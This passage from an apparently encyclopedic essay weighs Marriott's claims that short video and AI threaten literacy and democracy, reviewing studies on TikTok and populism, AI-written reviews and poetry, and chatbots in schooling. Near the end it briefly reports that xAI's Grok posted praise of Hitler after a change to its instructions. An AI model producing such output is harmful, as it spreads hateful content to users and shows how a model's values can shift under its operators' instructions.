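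Even a proven effect on voting would not show that video helps populists by bypassing thought. In the first German study, before the comparison over time, Telegram, which is mainly a messaging app, had a stronger link with AfD votes than TikTok did. Instagram, which is full of short videos, had a negative link. So did Reddit, which does fit Marriott's theory, since Reddit is mostly text. Tukiainen and colleagues note that earlier research in the United States associated TikTok use with support for liberal politicians. Who is posting seems to matter a lot. The Finns Party had 13 members of parliament on TikTok and the largest following of any Finnish party. But the Greens had the second largest, and TikTok use was not associated with votes for the left-liberal parties, so an early start may not be the whole explanation.

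Marriott also quotes the writer Ian Leslie, who calls TikTok "rocket fuel for populists". In *Why Is TikTok Such Rocket Fuel For Populists?*, Leslie (2025) begins with a graph about Romania's presidential election. He admits that age might explain what it shows, since the far-right candidate did well among the young and the young use TikTok more. He argues more broadly that populists have succeeded at once in so many countries, rich and poor, with high and low immigration, that no economic or social cause fits them all, which leaves social media. But these countries have more in common than social media, and Leslie may not have considered every cause they share. In *Radicalized by TikTok and Co.?*, Quent and Stein, who surveyed 2,099 Germans aged 16 to 27, describe the actual influence of far-right content on social media as "poorly researched".

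### Reaction, morality and closed libraries

The Griffith Review critic suspects that Marriott's alarm is merely reactionary. A newspaper columnist owes his standing to print, and may mistake a threat to his own position for a threat to civilisation. The critic admits that arguing from a man's circumstances is normally a fallacy, but still does so. Marriott's circumstances are a reason to check his evidence, but they don't show whether it is sound. The charge of circular reasoning is more serious. If literacy is the cornerstone of civilisation by definition, any fall in reading will look like civilisational decline. Marriott avoids this problem only where he has a separate measure of decline, which for democracy is the TikTok votes.

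The title of his book invites the same suspicion. In the essay, Marriott says that learning last broke off when Rome fell, then admits in a footnote that this is "simplistic (though I hope rhetorically forceful)". He insists that literacy did decline in late antiquity. According to Gottlieb, Marriott concedes in the book that the medieval Dark Ages were not as dim as their name suggests.

Belshaw, who wrote after hearing Marriott on a BBC podcast, calls Marriott's case "a moral argument dressed in statistics". He thinks Marriott wants people to share a canon of great books and presents this wish as an analysis of why democracy is in trouble. Belshaw points out that the podcast named Donald Trump and Boris Johnson but none of the left-wing politicians who have risen through social media. It also left out the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, which organised through screens. A medium that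 helps demagogues but also helps people protest against dictators is not simply hostile to democracy.

Belshaw attributes populism to austerity. He cites economists who linked cuts to public services in Britain with support for the far right, on the reasoning that people lose some faith in the state when they lose their doctor's surgery. *Considering the assumptions of the technocentric model of democratic flourishing and decay* offers an institutional explanation for the United States, in which the Republican Party cannot distance itself from extremists because it has become entangled with online movements such as QAnon. Leslie would answer that populism has also thrived in places that were getting richer. These explanations are compatible, and Marriott lists economics among the forces that his "highly simplified account" leaves out.

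Belshaw is less fair when he accuses Marriott of blaming people for not reading. Marriott mainly blames the technology companies, which he accuses of "actively working to destroy human enlightenment". But Belshaw has found a real omission, since the essay mentions libraries only when discussing the England of the coffee houses and the fall of Rome. Nearly 800 public libraries closed in England between 2010 and 2019, and children with no books at home mostly find books elsewhere. Anyone who thinks that democracy depends on reading should care about those closures at least as much as about TikTok.

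## Artificial intelligence, writers and readers

Marriott's complaint about smartphones concerns readers, but he worries about generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) mostly on behalf of writers. He has discussed it publicly since at least 29 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when he was the guest on *AI and the threat to the arts* (2023), an Engelsberg Ideas podcast about whether the technology posed an existential threat to the arts.

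### The Rachel Papers experiment

In June 2025 Marriott fed an AI app enough material for it to write a review of *The Rachel Papers*, Martin Amis's first novel, and posted the result on social media. The Secret Author (2025), a pseudonymous columnist in The Critic, reports in *Are we really "post-literate" now?* that Marriott concluded the ability to write coherently would soon be superfluous. UnHerd quotes his tweet suggesting that "you could submit… to a magazine and get published".

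People mocked Marriott for it. The Secret Author reports that other judges thought the AI-written review passable but "rather obviously fabricated", and says Marriott slightly overstated his case, because literary people have always believed their trade was about to collapse. UnHerd calls the review a pastiche of an older style of reviewing that used more adjectives.

The experiment proved little either way. Everyone knew that a machine had written the review, so the label may have influenced the people who found it obviously fake. The choice of book also made the task easy, since critics have been writing about *The Rachel Papers* since 1973.

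A better test came by accident on 6 January 2026, when the New York Times published a review by the English novelist Alex Preston, who had used an AI tool to "expand and smooth" a draft that was too short. Almost three months passed before anyone alerted the paper. UnHerd considers Marriott "half-vindicated", which seems about right. Editors at the New York Times had failed to spot machine-assisted prose, but Preston had written a draft himself and already had the commission. His review also repeated passages from a Guardian review almost word for word. Sam Leith, the Spectator's literary editor, expects few such cases, because most critics file before there are many other reviews to copy.

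### From the essay to the book

Three months after the experiment, Marriott had almost dropped AI from his argument. He names it once in his essay on the post-literate society, in brackets at the end of a list of things that students have grown up with: short videos, computer games, addictive algorithms "(and, increasingly, AI)". He may also have had it in mind when he warned that technology companies were wiping out middle-class jobs. Saying so little about AI was reasonable, since most of the declines he describes began before ChatGPT existed.

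He said more in a podcast conversation with Ian Leslie, probably also in 2025. Leslie recalls in *NEW POD* that Marriott was "quite worried about how good the chatbots have got at writing" and wondered whether human writers, especially journalists, were doomed. A listener commenting on Leslie's site noticed that Marriott's main objection was the damage to his own profession, while Leslie kept looking for a deeper reason to leave writing to humans.

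By late April 2026, Marriott was even more impressed by AI writing. In *Declining fertility optimism, architecture is getting better, the politicisation of the humanities*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that it had "improved immensely in the last few months". He thought that, with the right prompt, it was often very hard to tell from human work. He was puzzled that people talked less than they used to about the threat to writers, and depressed by an Economist podcast in which a journalist's colleagues could not really tell his column from a machine's.

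*The New Dark Ages* treats AI as one of several threats to literacy, according to *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, the critic Henry Oliver's review in The Common Reader. The smartphone is still "the real villain", in the words of Sagar (2026), a political theorist at King's College London who reviewed the book for UnHerd.

Marriott is not known to have commented on AI safety, regulation or catastrophic risk, a leading concern of many longtermists. His closest known remark is in the same newsletter, where he discussed early deaths in English-speaking countries, many of them linked to unemployment and isolation. He thought these deaths had alarming implications for "the potential coming wave of AI unemployment".

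### Can a machine write well?

Marriott answered yes in June 2025, and more firmly in 2026. The best evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They asked three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and graduates of creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers, 28 of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

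When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favours the humans. Ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The typical cost was $81 an author.

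So Marriott and the people who mocked him could both have been right in 2025. A chatbot's review of Amis could look fake to a practised critic and good to most other people, and a model trained on the right books might have fooled the critic too. But the test measured only imitation over a page or so, not whether a machine could sustain a novel or notice something new about a book.

Earlier research on poetry had found the same split between expert and ordinary readers. *GPT Poetry* describes experiments in which Porter and Machery compared poems by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, with lesser-known work by ten poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. *Technologies of Literature* objects that these readers read little poetry and liked what was formulaic and unintimidating. That is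 a fair objection to calling the poems good, but it does little to reassure anyone who has to sell writing to the general public.

Oliver thinks literary people should settle such questions by using the software. In The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, he argues that they would never give an opinion of a book they had not read, yet many condemn AI based on newspaper columns about it. He adds in The Common Reader's *ai and the future of literature* that dismissing AI as a "slop machine" is narrow.

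His own tests in early 2025 gave mixed results. GPT-4.5 wrote serviceable love poems but could not write four lines in slant rhyme, the near-rhyme that Emily Dickinson used. A chatbot set up to mark poems gave sensible marks to Dickinson (95 out of 100) and William McGonagall, a famously bad Victorian poet (61), but then marked a machine's imitation of *Paradise Lost* as highly as Dickinson. The Common Reader suggests that AI may be developing a taste of its own, though a more mundane explanation is that models overrate writing that resembles their own.

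Marriott passes Oliver's test because he tried AI before despairing of it. But models change so quickly that opinions based on using them soon go out of date, including Oliver's opinion of GPT-4.5.

### Do readers care who wrote it?

Marriott has not directly said whether readers will care if a human wrote what they read. His fear for journalists makes sense only if many won't, because otherwise newspapers could keep their customers by promising that humans had written every word.

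His newsletter of April 2026 offers one piece of evidence, taken from the New York Times. A romance novelist called Ms Hart used to publish 10 to 12 books a year. With AI she produced more than 200 in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, earning a six-figure sum. That is at most

50,000 / 200 = 250 copies per book.

She made her money from volume, and no single title was a great success. Her sales don't show that readers were indifferent to AI, since some may not have known about it.

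Blind comparisons can't show whether readers care that a machine wrote something, because they hide that fact. Experiments with online product reviews provide better evidence. People thought a review was worse when they were told that a machine had written it, whether or not this was true. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the reviews as based on verified customers' experiences. People seem to have been bothered less by the machine's prose than by the suspicion that nobody had used the product.

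The same suspicion would seriously damage a book review. *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, a response to the Preston affair, argues that critics have a pact with writers and readers, who assume that the critic has at least read the book and thought about it. The technology writer Jasmine Sun, who followed Marriott as a guest on Leslie's podcast, was more hopeful than Marriott, partly because people still look for a human connection. If both are right, reporters who go and see things for themselves are fairly safe. Columnists are more exposed because a machine can produce opinions without any reporting, although many readers follow a columnist as much for the person as the opinions.

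### What people lose when they stop writing

In June 2025 Marriott talked about writing as a skill that was losing its value. By September he was describing it as a way of thinking, in which authors must put their arguments together sentence by sentence. "I feel that agony now", he added. This was a shift of emphasis rather than a change of mind. He did not apply the idea to chatbots, but it implies that people who have a machine write for them will think less.

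A large experiment on mathematics gives that idea qualified support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand Turkish high school students into three groups for practice sessions. One group had only books and notes, another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the third had a tutor version of the chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books group.

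The harm came from software that would give students the answer, which is how most people use a chatbot to write an essay. The tutor avoided this harm, but students who did far better with it in practice showed no clear gain in the exam. Oliver is more optimistic, and says in The Common Reader that students can learn twice as much with an AI tutor as in some classes. Both results are possible because tutors and classes vary.

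Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) studied essay writing in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, though with only 54 people. Of the 18 who wrote with ChatGPT, 15 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 who wrote unaided. This shows that the ChatGPT group paid little attention to their own essays, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at thinking.

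According to The Common Reader, the OECD's latest figures on teenagers show that students who had AI summarise texts or do their research scored much lower than those who did not. Regular users who had also learned about AI at school scored slightly higher than others in science. These are only correlations, and weaker students may be more likely to ask for summaries.

Sagar spent a Saturday reporting university students who appeared to have pasted AI text into their resits. They were resitting because he had caught them doing the same thing in April. He points out that honest students lose out if others cheat, and that lecturers would have an easier life if they pretended not to notice.

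### More text and fewer readers

Marriott claims in his book that "the text-based internet … is dying now". Gottlieb finds this odd when AI is flooding the internet with words. According to a study Oliver cites in The Common Reader, 24% of press releases and 18% of financial consumer complaints showed signs of machine writing by September 2024.

The puzzle goes away if "dying" refers to people writing and reading at length rather than to the number of words online. A company can now have one machine write a long report and its customers can have another summarise it, so people may read less even as more text is produced. But Marriott's phrase is still too sweeping, because people who use chatbots read much of the output.

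In an early 2025 essay on jasmi.news, Sun argues that chatbots are helping to revive oral culture, in Walter Ong's sense, because they bring back learning by conversation. Her example is a 20-year-old engineer who spent many hours coaxing Claude into helping him build a nuclear fusor, as an apprentice might win over a master. In an oral culture, people judge an idea partly by who is speaking, and Sun fears that users will trust a chatbot because it seems friendly. She notes that OpenAI found that testers trusted ChatGPT's humanlike voice too much.

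This is more convincing about manners than about memory. Speakers in the oral cultures Ong described lost whatever they did not repeat, whereas a chatbot leaves a transcript that the user can reread and check. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Marriott quotes with interest, describes the oddity better when he says that people now have a conversational relationship with a machine trained on text.

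Sun had first spent over $200 getting chatbots to write the essay. That version went viral, and she admits it was in some ways better than her own. She wrote hers anyway, "because I wanted to learn".

Oliver thinks AI might benefit democracy. He argues in The Common Reader that today's chatbots mostly express liberal, Enlightenment values, so people who stop reading might absorb those values from AI, much as people who could not read once heard newspapers read aloud. Marriott's book holds that the practice of reading itself passes these values on. Oliver replies that the book also credits social prestige with spreading them, and that AI might have a similarly diffuse effect.

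But the values of a chatbot depend on the company that runs it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler after a change to its instructions. Oliver accepts that the guardrails are what matter, and that this leaves a great deal up to an elite. People who heard the news read aloud in a pub could at least find another newspaper, or someone who had read one, and chatbot users can do the same only if they still have the habit of checking.
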